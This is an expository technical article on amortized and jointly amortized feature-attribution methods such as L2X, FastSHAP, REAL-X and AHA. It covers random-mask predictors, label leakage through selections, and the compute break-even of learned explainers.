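# Amortized and Joint Amortized Explanation Methods for Feature Attribution

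## What a learned explainer is and why one would train it

Feature attribution identifies which parts of an input mattered for a model's prediction, such as words in a text, pixels in an image or entries in a patient's record. The result can be a score for every feature or a short list of the important ones. Most attribution methods start from scratch on each prediction. An amortized explanation method instead trains a neural network once to produce explanations, and each explanation then takes one pass through that network. The founding papers appeared between 2017 and 2021, and researchers are still publishing new variants.

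In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) trained a small convolutional network to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and it was right on about 90% of the test reviews. One reviewer "thought this film was unrealistic, boring and way too long", and the network labeled the review negative. A reader can guess which words led to that label. Another review attacks a Bollywood film as a "rookie mistake", but the network labeled it positive. The words that led to this error are much harder to guess, and whoever has to fix the network would want a list of them.

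Such lists have exposed bad models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words behind one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, a problem the accuracy figure did not reveal.

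### The smallest set that predicts as well as everything

Ordinary feature selection picks one set of useful features for a whole dataset. Instance-wise feature selection picks a separate set for each example, since the words that settle one review need not even occur in the next. Write x for an input with d features, S for a set of feature positions, and x_S for the values at those positions. The aim, as Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, put it, is the smallest S for which

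p(y | x_S) = p(y | x)

The right-hand side is the distribution of the label y given the full input. The left-hand side is the distribution of y given only the selected values, averaged over what the other values might have been.

One of their synthetic datasets illustrates this demand. Eleven features are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(x1·x2)). For practically every example the answer is S = {1, 2}, because the other nine features are noise. Feature 1 alone doesn't help predict the label, because x2 is as likely to be positive as negative, so the label's probability stays at one half whatever value x1 takes. The same is true of feature 2, so a method that tested each feature on its own would discard both.

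On real data, a small set of features rarely satisfies the equality exactly. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, describes three ways to relax it. One can find the smallest set whose predictive value reaches some threshold, find the best set of exactly k features, or maximize predictive value minus a penalty λ for each feature. L2X, the method of Chen and colleagues, fixes k. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) uses the penalty, so it can select sets of different sizes for different examples.

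A set carries less information than a list of scores. It does not rank its members, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) notes that this makes sets awkward to evaluate by the common test of deleting or inserting features in order of importance. Some authors use "attribution" only for scores. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of the field, defines it as splitting a single prediction into per-feature contributions. It also warns that most attribution methods measure association, so a high score does not show that intervening on the feature would change the prediction. This warning also applies to selected sets.

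### Explaining the model or explaining the data

The equation doesn't specify where the label comes from. If the labels come from humans, S contains the words that reveal the reviewer's opinion, and the explanation is about the data. If the labels are the network's own outputs, S contains the words from which one could recover the network's output, and the explanation is about the model. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) defines the goal so that it covers both cases. The two sources can give opposite labels, as they do for the Bollywood review, where the human label is negative and the network's is positive. Explaining a model is also convenient because the network can label any review, so training the explainer requires no human labels. Chen and colleagues could also train on the network's full class probabilities instead of only its most likely class.

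Taking labels from the model does not make the explanation a description of the model's inner workings. Suppose two columns of a table always agree and the model uses only the first. Knowing the second column tells you the first, so either one alone satisfies the equation, and a selector can meet the goal by returning the second, which the model never uses. For Shapley values, a kind of score discussed below, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether this is a fault depends on the application. In their credit risk and biological discovery examples, different ways of treating the absent features worked better. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a drawback of each. Filling in absent features without regard to the present ones means querying the model on combinations that never occur in practice, while sampling them to fit the present ones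 introduces the errors of whatever model estimates that fit.

### Why explaining one prediction at a time is slow

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a classifier's output on a review by deleting a random selection of words, running the classifier on what is left, and repeating this N times. It then weights each altered copy by its closeness to the original and fits a linear model, with at most K words, to the classifier's outputs. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. LIME repeats this whole procedure for every new review. With N = 5,000, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining a single prediction of Inception, a large image network of the time, took around ten minutes.

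SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) has more theory behind it than LIME, but it also requires a separate computation for each input. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) grouped LIME and five other methods into a class whose feature scores, plus a base value, add up at least approximately to the model's output. They proved that only one assignment of scores in this class meets a short list of conditions they consider desirable, and it is the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature joins the features already present, averaged over every order in which features could join. Computing it exactly for d features requires all 2^d subsets, which is a 70-digit number for an IMDB review of average length (231 words). Their approximation, Kernel SHAP, samples some subsets, estimates the model's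 output for each by filling in the absent features from background data, and then fits a weighted linear regression to recover the scores for that one input.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) measured how much computation the repetition takes by comparing Kernel SHAP with FastSHAP, a network that outputs estimated Shapley values directly. On three tabular datasets, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy of one pass through FastSHAP. To explain 1,000 images, Kernel SHAP took 454 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 1,090 on Imagenette. FastSHAP took about two and a half seconds on either, after some hours of training. At half a minute to a minute per image, Kernel SHAP is fast enough for a radiologist with one puzzling scan, but too slow to explain every prediction of a system in heavy use. It also makes searching a whole dataset for flaws like the newsgroup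 one very tedious.

In bookkeeping, amortizing means spreading one expense over many uses. An amortized explainer replaces the separate search for each input x with a single search for the parameters of a network that maps any x to its explanation. The network is trained to perform well on average over the training data. Because all inputs share its parameters, what it learns about "boring" in one review helps it explain thousands of others. *GRAIL* (2026), for example, computes exact but slow attributions for time series, then trains a network to reproduce them in one pass. When that network had no extra input for position in the series, it learned only to output the average of its targets.

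Speed alone does not justify training an explainer, because gradient methods are already fast. They measure how sharply the output responds to small changes in the input or in an intermediate layer. GradCAM, a well-known example, explained the same thousand images in about twenty seconds with no explainer to train. *Have We Learned to Explain?* argues that gradient methods do not optimize any measure of whether the explanation is right, and cites experiments by Hooker and colleagues in which many gradient-based rankings were often no better than random ones. A learned explainer is trained to optimize such a measure, so the quality of its explanations depends a good deal on which measure is used.

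### Selector, mask and predictor

Methods that choose a subset of features use two networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the full input x and gives each feature a probability of being kept. Sampling from these probabilities produces the mask s, a vector with a 1 for each feature to keep and a 0 for each feature to hide. A 0 or a reserved "missing" value replaces each hidden feature. The predictor receives only this masked input, written m(x, s), and outputs a probability for each label.

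The clause about the unrealistic, boring film has eleven words, including its opening "I". The mask 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 keeps "unrealistic" and "boring". In this example, the predictor sees those two words and nine blanks, and gives "negative" a probability of 0.90. A mask's score is the log-likelihood of the correct label minus a sparsity penalty of λ for each word kept. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave that label, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks. With λ = 0.05 and invented probabilities, four masks compare as follows.

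| Words kept | Probability of "negative" | Log-likelihood | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| boring | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| unrealistic, boring | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| unrealistic, boring, way, too, long | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.25 | −0.28 |

The two-word mask scores best here, but the five-word mask would score best at λ = 0.01, and "boring" alone would at λ = 0.2. The data don't determine λ, so someone has to choose how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting for their image datasets that kept the fewest features while accuracy stayed within 5% of that of a model with access to all features.

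The average of this score over examples and over random masks is the general objective:

maximize E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ · (number of ones in s) ]

Here q is the predictor and s comes from the selector. L2X has no λ term because it already limits the selection to k features.

The connection between this objective and the smallest sufficient set runs through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from p to q is the average of log p − log q over outcomes that follow p, or in other words the log-likelihood one gives up by predicting with q when p is the truth. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the selection goal holds exactly when the divergence between p(y | x) and p(y | x_S) is zero. Ellinson and colleagues split that divergence into two parts:

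KL = E[log p(y | x)] − E[log p(y | x_S)]

The first part does not involve S, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing the second expectation, which is the expected log-likelihood of the label given the selected values. Chen and colleagues reach the same quantity from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between the selected features and the label equals this expected log-likelihood plus a constant.

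The last substitution replaces p(y | x_S), which is unknown, with the output of a predictor network. Each possible set S has its own distribution, so a single network that accepts any masked input has to approximate all of them. Chen and colleagues cut or padded their reviews to 400 words, and there are about 2.6 × 10^19 ways to choose ten of those words.

### A fixed predictor or a jointly trained one

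Methods differ mainly in how the predictor is trained. Some keep it fixed while the selector learns. The fixed predictor may be the model being explained, as in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, which trains a masking network against a frozen classifier. However, a model trained only on complete inputs can respond erratically when many features are masked. The fixed predictor may instead be a separate model already trained to handle missing features. Other methods train the selector and predictor together, so that the predictor adapts to the masks it will actually receive.

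An amortized explanation method (AEM) trains one explainer for all inputs and then explains each input in a single forward pass, whether or not it also trains the predictor. FastSHAP is an AEM, even though it outputs scores rather than selecting features. A joint amortized explanation method (JAM) is an AEM that trains its selector and predictor together on one objective. *Have We Learned to Explain?* introduced the term JAM for L2X and INVASE.

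Chen and colleagues derive L2X from a reasonable argument for joint training. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the true p(y | x_S) with any other distribution can only lower the expected log-likelihood. The joint objective is therefore a lower bound on the desired objective, and a better predictor tightens the bound. But the argument relies on the assumption that the predictor uses only the values of the selected features. A masked input also reveals which features were masked, and a predictor trained alongside the selector can learn to use that information to predict y.

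## Explainers trained against a predictor that stays fixed

A predictor cannot learn to extract information from the selector's choices if its weights stay fixed while the explainer trains. The earliest amortized explainers had a fixed predictor because they used the model being explained instead of a separate one. They masked part of the input and gave the result to that model.

### Masks scored by the original model

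Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a network to draw masks for an image classifier. The network takes an image X and a class c, such as "beagle", and returns a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask blends the image with a filler picture A:

Φ(X, M) = X·M + A·(1 − M)

Pixels where M is near 1 survive, and filler covers those where M is near 0. Training adjusts the mask network, and leaves the classifier alone, to minimize

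λ1·TV(M) + λ2·AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(X, M)) + λ3·f_c(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ4

Here f_c is the classifier's probability for class c, TV(M) is the sum of squared differences between neighboring mask values, and AV(M) is the mask's average value. The first two terms favor smooth, small masks. The third term decreases as f_c rises on the kept region, and the fourth decreases as f_c falls on the rest of the picture.

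The fourth term is there because the smallest region that the classifier can recognize may be a poor explanation. In one photograph of seals, a small patch showing part of a whiskered face made the classifier over 90% confident, though a person would struggle to name the animal from it. The smallest region whose removal stopped the classifier from recognizing the seals was much larger and contained all the evidence for them.

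When training always supplied the correct class, the network ignored the class and masked whatever object dominated the picture. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a false class 30% of the time and in those cases applied only the penalty on mask area, so the best mask for "beagle" on a picture without a beagle was an empty one. The trained network processed more than a hundred images a second, while searching for a mask directly usually takes over a hundred steps per image. Its masks also located objects nearly as well as a system trained on hand-drawn boxes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, boxes drawn around the masks failed to match the object in 36.7% of cases, compared with 34.3% for that system.

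This kind of training passes gradients through the classifier, which rules out models such as decision forests. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) needs only the model's outputs. It removes one feature at a time from each training example, records how much the model's loss rises, and divides each increase by the sum of the increases for that example. Suppose the loss on a review is 0.10, and it rises to 0.40 without "boring", to 0.20 without "unrealistic", and not at all without any other word. The increases are 0.30 and 0.10, so "boring" gets 0.75 and "unrealistic" gets 0.25. An explainer network then learns to predict these proportions from the review by minimizing the KL divergence between the target proportions and its own. Once trained, the explainer needs neither the label nor the model.

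Computing the targets takes one model evaluation per feature plus one for the intact input. For the 9,469 training images of Imagenette, each cut into 196 squares, this takes about 1.9 million evaluations. Because features are removed one at a time, the targets also understate the importance of redundant ones. If either "boring" or "unrealistic" is enough on its own to produce the classifier's prediction, removing one changes nothing and both words score near zero. To measure uncertainty, Schwab and Karlen trained several CXPlain explainers on resampled copies of the data, took the median of their scores, and recorded the spread. Scores with wide spreads tended to be inaccurate on new data.

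LTX (Barkan, Asher, Eshel and colleagues, 2023) returns to training the explainer with gradients. Its paper has the same title as the L2X paper, *Learning to Explain*. The explainer starts as a copy of the model it explains. For a vision transformer that cuts an image into 196 patches, it takes the image and gives each patch a score between 0 and 1. These scores form a mask that blends the image with a single constant value, which training also adjusts. The loss is the cross-entropy between the frozen model's output on the masked image and the class being explained, plus a penalty on large mask values.

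LTX pretrains its explainer on just 1,000 images, one per ImageNet class, and then fine-tunes it for up to 25 steps on each image to be explained, so the method is only partly amortized. Fine-tuning keeps whichever version of the explainer does best on a perturbation test for that image. The paper compares LTX with other methods on the same kind of test, so part of any lead there may come from this selection.

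### What a hidden feature looks like to the model

All three methods hide features by replacing them with something else, which the model processes as ordinary input rather than as missing information. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green patch, which removes whatever was underneath but also resembles grass, so it can raise the predicted probability of animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes. Optimization can also accidentally produce a mask that is useless as an explanation. In their example, a mask changes a photograph of a tabby cat so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference, but the classifier no longer recognizes the cat.

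These are out-of-distribution inputs: they are unlike anything in the training data, so nothing in training determined the model's output for them. A small table shows how bad this can be. Suppose two columns always agree, both 1 or both −1 and equally often, and compare two models:

- model A outputs σ(4·x1)
- model B outputs σ(4·x1·x2²)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). In every real row x2² equals 1, so the models agree everywhere, and both output 0.98 for a row of ones. Now hide the second column by setting it to 0, which is also its mean. Model A still outputs 0.98, but model B outputs 0.50. No amount of checking on real rows would reveal the difference. An explainer scored by model B would learn that x1 alone is useless, although x1 alone settles the prediction.

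Better fillers help somewhat. Dabkowski and Gal drew a new filler each time, using a blurred copy of the image in half the cases and a random color with noise in the rest, so that the mask network could not adapt to any one filler. But blurring barely changes an image of a seashore or a mountain, and blackening leaves black pixels unchanged. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not count as removal, since the blurred image still depends on the pixels it was supposed to hide.

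Another option is to retrain the model on masked inputs, as Hooker and colleagues did for the masks of each explanation method they tested. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) point out in *Don't be fooled* that this takes a lot of computation, and that the retrained model can learn to predict the label from which inputs are masked. The model should be able to handle masked inputs in general without having trained on the masks a particular explainer produces.

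### A predictor trained on random masks

A random-mask predictor meets this need. During its training, a coin flip for each feature decides whether to hide it, with probability one half and without regard to the input or the label. A special value that no real feature takes fills each gap, so a hidden entry never looks like a genuine zero. The training objective is

minimize E_x E_s [ KL( p(y | x) ‖ q(y | m(x, s)) ) ]

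where s is the random mask and q the predictor. When the goal is to explain a model, the model's output takes the place of p(y | x).

At the optimum, the predictor gives the right answer for every set S. To see why, collect all the training cases in which the mask was S and the visible values were x_S. The coin flips ignored the input and the label, so knowing that the mask was S adds nothing to what x_S already reveals. The labels of these cases therefore follow p(y | x_S). The part of the objective that depends on q is its negative log-likelihood, and for these cases its average is

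−Σ_y p(y | x_S) · log q(y | m(x, s)) = H + KL( p(y | x_S) ‖ q(y | m(x, s)) )

H is the entropy of p(y | x_S), and no choice of q can change it. The divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when

q(y | m(x, s)) = p(y | x_S)

The full objective averages such terms over all 2^d masks, each with positive weight 1/2^d. A flexible enough network can minimize every term at once. If the labels come from a model f, then by the same reasoning the optimal predictor outputs the average of f's output over all inputs that share the visible values, as Jethani and colleagues state for their version. In the two-column table, a random-mask predictor given x1 = 1 with the other column masked outputs 0.98 for both model A and model B.

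An early Shapley method that Covert and colleagues describe trained a separate model for every subset of features. A census table with 12 features would require 4,096 models, so using one network instead greatly reduces the amount of training.

The derivation holds for any mask distribution that gives every subset some probability, but the choice of distribution matters in practice because a real network trains for a limited time. If a fair coin flip decides whether to keep each word, a 231-word review keeps about 115 words, give or take 8. A mask that keeps only ten is about fourteen standard deviations below the average, so none will appear in training. A selector will constantly produce such masks, though, and the predictor will have to extrapolate. FastSHAP's random-mask predictor is instead trained on masks drawn from the Shapley kernel, described below, which favors very small and very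 large subsets. For the same review, about a quarter of those masks would keep ten words or fewer.

A fixed predictor of this kind cannot learn a code in which the selector's choice of words signals the label. Suppose a selector keeps only "film" from every positive review and only "this" from every negative one, though both words are equally common in both kinds of review. A predictor trained with this selector would learn that "film" alone means "positive", and its log-likelihood would approach zero, the best possible value. The random-mask predictor was instead trained on reviews where words were kept at random, so "film" did not predict the label. Given only "film", it outputs 0.50, for a log-likelihood of −0.69, the same as for an empty selection. Training the selector does not change this output, so the selector does better by keeping an informative word such as "boring". REAL-X trains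 its selector against a random-mask predictor for this reason, and EVAL-X uses one to test the selections of other methods.

The protection has limits. Real predictors fall short of the optimum, and a selector will learn to choose masks where the predictor's errors raise the selector's score. The original classifier is also a fixed predictor, and it still got the tabby cat wrong. The argument also concerns only the score. Someone who knows how a selector tends to choose words might still infer more from which words it chose than from the words themselves.

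### Shapley values in a single pass

Jethani and colleagues trained FastSHAP against a random-mask predictor. Let v(S) be the probability this predictor assigns to a class given only the features in S. Suppose a review contains two informative words, and the probability of "negative" is 0.50 with neither visible, 0.80 with only "boring", 0.70 with only "unrealistic" and 0.90 with both. "Boring" adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average over both orders, is 0.25. "Unrealistic" adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.40, the full rise from 0.50 to 0.90.

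Training a network to copy such values would require computing them first for thousands of examples, which is the expense that amortization was supposed to remove. FastSHAP avoids it with an older result that characterizes Shapley values as the solution to a regression problem. Among all scores φ that add up to v(all) − v(∅), the Shapley values are the ones that minimize

E_S [ ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i in S} φ_i )² ]

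In words, the scores of any group of features should come as close as possible to predicting what the group achieves. The subsets follow the Shapley kernel, which leaves out the empty and the full set and gives a subset with k of the d features a probability proportional to

(d − 1) / ( C(d, k) · k · (d − k) )

where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of size k. Kernel SHAP solves this regression afresh for each input. FastSHAP makes the scores the output of a network, φ(x, y), and averages the same squared error over inputs, classes and subsets. One training step goes as follows:

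1. Draw an input x, a class y and a subset S.
2. Run the explainer to get a score for each feature.
3. Correct the scores so that they add up.
4. Compare the summed scores of the features in S with v(S) − v(∅), which takes a pass or two through the random-mask predictor.
5. Adjust the explainer's weights to reduce the squared error.

Training does not require any known Shapley values. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the network that minimizes the loss still outputs exact Shapley values.

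The correction in step 3 spreads the gap between v(all) − v(∅) and the sum of the raw scores evenly over the d features. In the example, raw scores of 0.30 and 0.20 would match each word's effect on its own, but they add up to 0.50 when the total should be 0.40. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives 0.25 and 0.15, which are exactly the Shapley values. The correction doesn't always give the exact values, but it never moves the scores further from them, because it projects the scores onto the plane of all vectors with the right sum, which contains the Shapley values. On the census data, correcting during training as well as afterwards cut the average distance to the Shapley values from 0.050 to 0.023.

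A single random subset per input gives very noisy gradients, so Jethani and colleagues drew 32 to 64 subsets per input for their tabular data and paired each subset with its complement. Both changes improved accuracy. On tabular data, the best sampling method in their comparison, which was more efficient than Kernel SHAP, needed at least 200 model evaluations to match one pass of FastSHAP. This advantage held on bank marketing data when they replaced the random-mask predictor with older ways of filling in missing features, so it comes from amortization itself. The choice of predictor affects what the scores mean. With a random-mask predictor, two columns that always agree share the credit equally, even if the model uses only one of them.

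For images the evidence is less direct, because nobody can compute the true Shapley values. The image tests instead measure how often a separate predictor, trained with fair-coin masks, still agrees with the original model as pixels are removed or added in order of their scores. Each test produces a curve, which is summarized by the area under it.

| | CIFAR-10, removing (lower is better) | CIFAR-10, adding (higher is better) | Imagenette, removing | Imagenette, adding |
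|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Kernel SHAP with a random-mask predictor | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Kernel SHAP with zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

FastSHAP ranks first when pixels are removed, though on Imagenette its lead over GradCAM is within the margin of error. When pixels are added, it does clearly worse than the version of Kernel SHAP that uses the same kind of predictor. Both methods estimate the same values, yet each clearly beats the other on one test, so at least one must be some way from the true values. The image version of FastSHAP also omits the correction that would guarantee its scores add up to the model's output.

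### Asking about one class can give the class away

FastSHAP takes a class as input, and so does the mask generator of Dabkowski and Gal. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues show that this creates a separate source of leakage, even when the predictor is fixed and perfect. They call a method class-dependent if its scores change with the class being explained, as they do in LIME, SHAP and GradCAM.

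A model might read a hospital discharge note containing the phrase "pt denies chest pain" and give the patient a 55% chance of readmission. An explanation for the class "readmitted" ranks words by how much they support readmission, so "denies" comes near the bottom. A reader who sees only the top words sees "chest pain" without the denial and may think the chance of readmission is 80%.

If the class being explained is the true label, the selected features can predict the label better than the whole input does. In the proof's example, feature x1 is uniform between 0 and 1, feature x2 always equals 1/2, and the label is 1 with probability (x1 + x2)/2. The explanation selects x1 when it favors the true label and otherwise selects x2, which is uninformative. Suppose x1 = 0.2, so that label 1 has a probability of 0.35. If the true label is 0, the explanation selects x1, and the label's probability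 is 0.65, the same as with both features. If the true label is 1, the explanation selects x2, and the label's probability rises from 0.35 to 0.50. The true label's probability is therefore never lower than with both features, and is sometimes higher. On average, the log-likelihood is −0.55 with the one selected feature and −0.65 with both.

If the predictor is accurate, an explanation that depends only on x cannot raise the expected log-likelihood above the full-input level, because the label follows p(y | x) and predicting with any other distribution can only lower it. A log-likelihood above that level is therefore a sign that the label has leaked into the explanation or that the predictor is inaccurate.

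People usually ask about the class the model predicts, which depends on x. The average gain then disappears, but a single explanation can still mislead. In a second example, x1 equals 1 in 80% of cases and x2 is a fair coin. The first of three classes has probability 1 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and 0.5 otherwise, so it is always the predicted class. When both features are 0, this class has probability 0.5, but an explanation that shows only x2 = 0 suggests 0.9, because x1 is usually 1.

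The remedy is to score subsets by how well they preserve the whole distribution over classes. Jethani and colleagues define

v(S) = −KL( q(y | x) ‖ q(y | m(x, s)) )

where q is the random-mask predictor, and compute Shapley values from that. Hiding "denies" now lowers v, since it moves the prediction away from 55%, and the word earns credit for keeping the prediction where it belongs. SHAP-KL solves the regression for each input separately, while FastSHAP-KL trains a network with the FastSHAP loss. Both return one list of scores per input instead of one per class.

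They tested ten methods on three medical tasks: detecting a conduction fault in electrocardiograms (ECGs), grading diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and predicting readmission from discharge notes with BERT, a language model. When the explanations used the true label, many class-dependent methods exceeded the full-input log-likelihood on all three tasks. The KL versions rarely did, and then only slightly. In theory, the KL versions cannot truly exceed this limit, so the size of their excess indicates how inaccurate the predictor is. The class-dependent methods exceeded the limit by more, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

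When the explanations used the predicted class, the remedy had mixed success. The table gives the log-likelihood averaged over selections of every size, and values closer to zero are better. SHAP-S is ordinary SHAP with a random-mask predictor.

| | Electrocardiograms | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
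| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |

The KL versions are better on electrocardiograms, and FastSHAP-KL is much better on retinal photographs. On text, they are slightly worse than the methods they were meant to improve, and plain LIME ties for first. The best possible explainer for this measure depends on the whole distribution, but it would optimize the top-ranked subsets directly, whereas a Shapley value averages over all subsets, including the majority that readers will never look at.

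Class-dependent scores can still be useful when the class is fixed in advance. For example, a chemist looking for molecules that stop a bacterium from growing cares only about that outcome, so they can score every molecule for the same class. The choice of class then reveals nothing about any particular molecule.

### When training pays for itself

An amortized explainer saves time only after enough explanations. If training takes T seconds, and each explanation takes t seconds instead of the rival's r, the number needed to break even is

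n = T / (r − t)

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) describes AHA, an explainer that takes an image and a class and returns a score for each pixel. Like the methods of 2017 to 2023, AHA trains against the frozen classifier itself. Its loss combines two standard tests. The first deletes regions in order of their scores, which should make the class probability fall quickly. The second inserts them into a blank image in the same order, which should make the probability rise quickly. Sorting has no useful gradient, so training replaces the hard ranking with a soft one, in which a region can be, for example, 70% in first place and 30% in second. Schinagl and colleagues expected training on single pixels to exploit artifacts, much as the mask that hid the tabby cat did, so they ranked whole grid squares and varied the grid's size and position at every step.

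Training took about 4.5 hours (16,200 seconds) on four GPUs, and each explanation then takes 0.016 seconds. MDA, which optimizes the same two tests separately for each image, takes 13.6 seconds per image. Dividing the training time by the difference gives about 1,190, the number of images at which the time saved equals the training time. The table also includes TIS and ViT-CX, two methods faster than MDA that remove patches and measure the model's response. The FastSHAP entry applies the same formula to the times that Jethani and colleagues report.

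| Explainer | Rival | Seconds saved per explanation | Explanations to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | MDA | 13.6 | 1,190 |
| AHA | TIS | 1.15 | 14,070 |
| AHA | ViT-CX | 0.84 | 19,190 |
| FastSHAP on Imagenette | Kernel SHAP | 65 | 134 |
| FastSHAP on CIFAR-10 | Kernel SHAP | 27 | 1,530 |
| FastSHAP on Imagenette | GradCAM | 0.016 | about 560,000 |
| FastSHAP on CIFAR-10 | GradCAM | 0.020 | about 2 million |

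The AHA figures use wall-clock time. Training used four GPUs, but the explanation timings used one, so the break-even points in GPU-hours are roughly four times higher, at about 4,800 explanations against MDA and 77,000 against ViT-CX. Shortening training to two hours cuts the break-even points by more than half, with a small loss of quality. AHA never breaks even against GradCAM, which takes 0.014 seconds on this classifier, so the reason to choose AHA over GradCAM would have to be better explanations.

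AHA does well on the insertion score minus the deletion score, but it leads only with extra computation for each image. In a single pass it scores 0.473, compared with 0.456 for MDA and 0.496 for TIS. Three gradient steps on the image being explained raise AHA's score to 0.527, but they also raise its time to 0.55 seconds and its break-even point against ViT-CX to about 52,000. AHA is trained on the insertion and deletion tests, so other measures are more informative. Single-pass AHA beats all three rivals on a measure that fills gaps with estimates from neighboring pixels, but MDA beats AHA on one that takes the size of the scores into account.

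The formula also applies only while the model stays the same. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, until it recognized all sunglasses pictures that had the circle. They then explained its predictions with the AHA network they had trained on the original classifier. In a single pass, the network highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. The circle appeared in the explanation only over several gradient steps through the new classifier. Finding such shortcuts is a main reason for wanting explanations, so a team that updates its model every week should count the compute for training the explainer every week, or at least run the extra steps.

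A faster explainer can be less accurate even when the model does not change. *GRAIL* divides an ECG into medically meaningful regions and scores each one with a Shapley-style calculation, in which a generative model redraws the absent regions so that the signal stays realistic. This takes 17.9 seconds per heartbeat, and a network trained with the FastSHAP loss is about a thousand times faster. On real ECGs, however, faithfulness fell from 0.872 to 0.556, measured as the rank correlation between regions' scores and the model's responses when the generator redraws those regions. (The paper's main comparison lists 0.828 for the slow method.) The paper describes the fast network as tracking the slow method, which seems generous, since Kernel SHAP reached 0.662 on ECGs in the main comparison. The fast network's scores still add up exactly to the change in the model's output because of a correction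 like FastSHAP's, so checking the sum would not reveal the drop in faithfulness.

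## L2X: choosing a fixed number of features by mutual information

In L2X, Chen and colleagues train a selector together with a new predictor instead of using a fixed one. Each explanation lists k features, where the user chooses k in advance. The model being explained only supplies class probabilities for the training inputs. No gradient passes through it, so it can be a decision forest or a neural network.

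### The most informative k features

A selection rule takes an input x and returns a set S of k features, possibly at random. L2X searches for the rule that maximizes the mutual information between the selected values and the model's label Y:

I(X_S; Y) = E[ log p(Y | X_S) − log p(Y) ]

Mutual information is the average gain in log-likelihood from predicting the class using the selected values instead of only the class frequencies. With two equally common classes, it lies between 0 and log 2 (about 0.69).

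One rule has to serve every input, but the search for it splits into a separate problem for each. Theorem 1 of the L2X paper states that the best rule picks

S*(x) = the set S of size k that minimizes E[ log 1/p(Y | x_S) ]

where Y follows the model's output for the full x. In information theory, log 1/p is the length of the shortest message that reports an event of probability p. So S*(x) contains the features from which one could report the model's label most briefly, on average.

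Since log p(Y) does not depend on the rule, maximizing the mutual information means maximizing the average of log p(Y | X_S). For each x, no set of size k has a higher expected value than S*(x), so no rule can have a higher average over all inputs. Conversely, a rule that picks a worse set for some fraction of the inputs has a lower average, because it cannot do better than S* on the rest. The proof assumes that p(y | x_S) is the same whatever led the rule to choose S, so it ignores any information about Y that the choice itself may carry.

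Under this criterion, a set scores well when it reproduces the model's uncertainty, even if another set would make one label look more certain. In the "pt denies chest pain" example, showing only "chest pain" raises the estimated chance of readmission from 55% to 80%, and the expected message length is 0.55·log(1/0.80) + 0.45·log(1/0.20) = 0.85. A set that keeps the estimate at 55% has an expected length of 0.69. The best rule would therefore keep "denies" if k allows. Jethani and colleagues later built this behavior into SHAP-KL.

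### A lower bound and a second network

L2X replaces the unknown p(y | x_S) with the output of its predictor, q, which Covert and colleagues class as a surrogate for the model. For any set S and any visible values, this lowers the expected log-likelihood by a KL divergence:

E[log p(Y | x_S)] − E[log q(Y | x_S)] = KL( p(y | x_S) ‖ q(y | x_S) )

The average of log q(Y | X_S), plus a constant, is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information. Chen and colleagues maximize this bound over both networks at once.

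While q is inaccurate, the bound can lead the selector to favor less informative features. Suppose the words in set A imply "negative" with probability 0.90, but q is still being trained and outputs 0.70. The expected log-likelihood for A is then −0.44, when an accurate q would give −0.33. Set B implies "negative" with probability 0.85, and q outputs exactly that, so B scores −0.42. The selector will favor B although A is more informative. Because q trains only on the sets that the selector draws, choosing B more often leaves fewer training examples to correct q's error on A.

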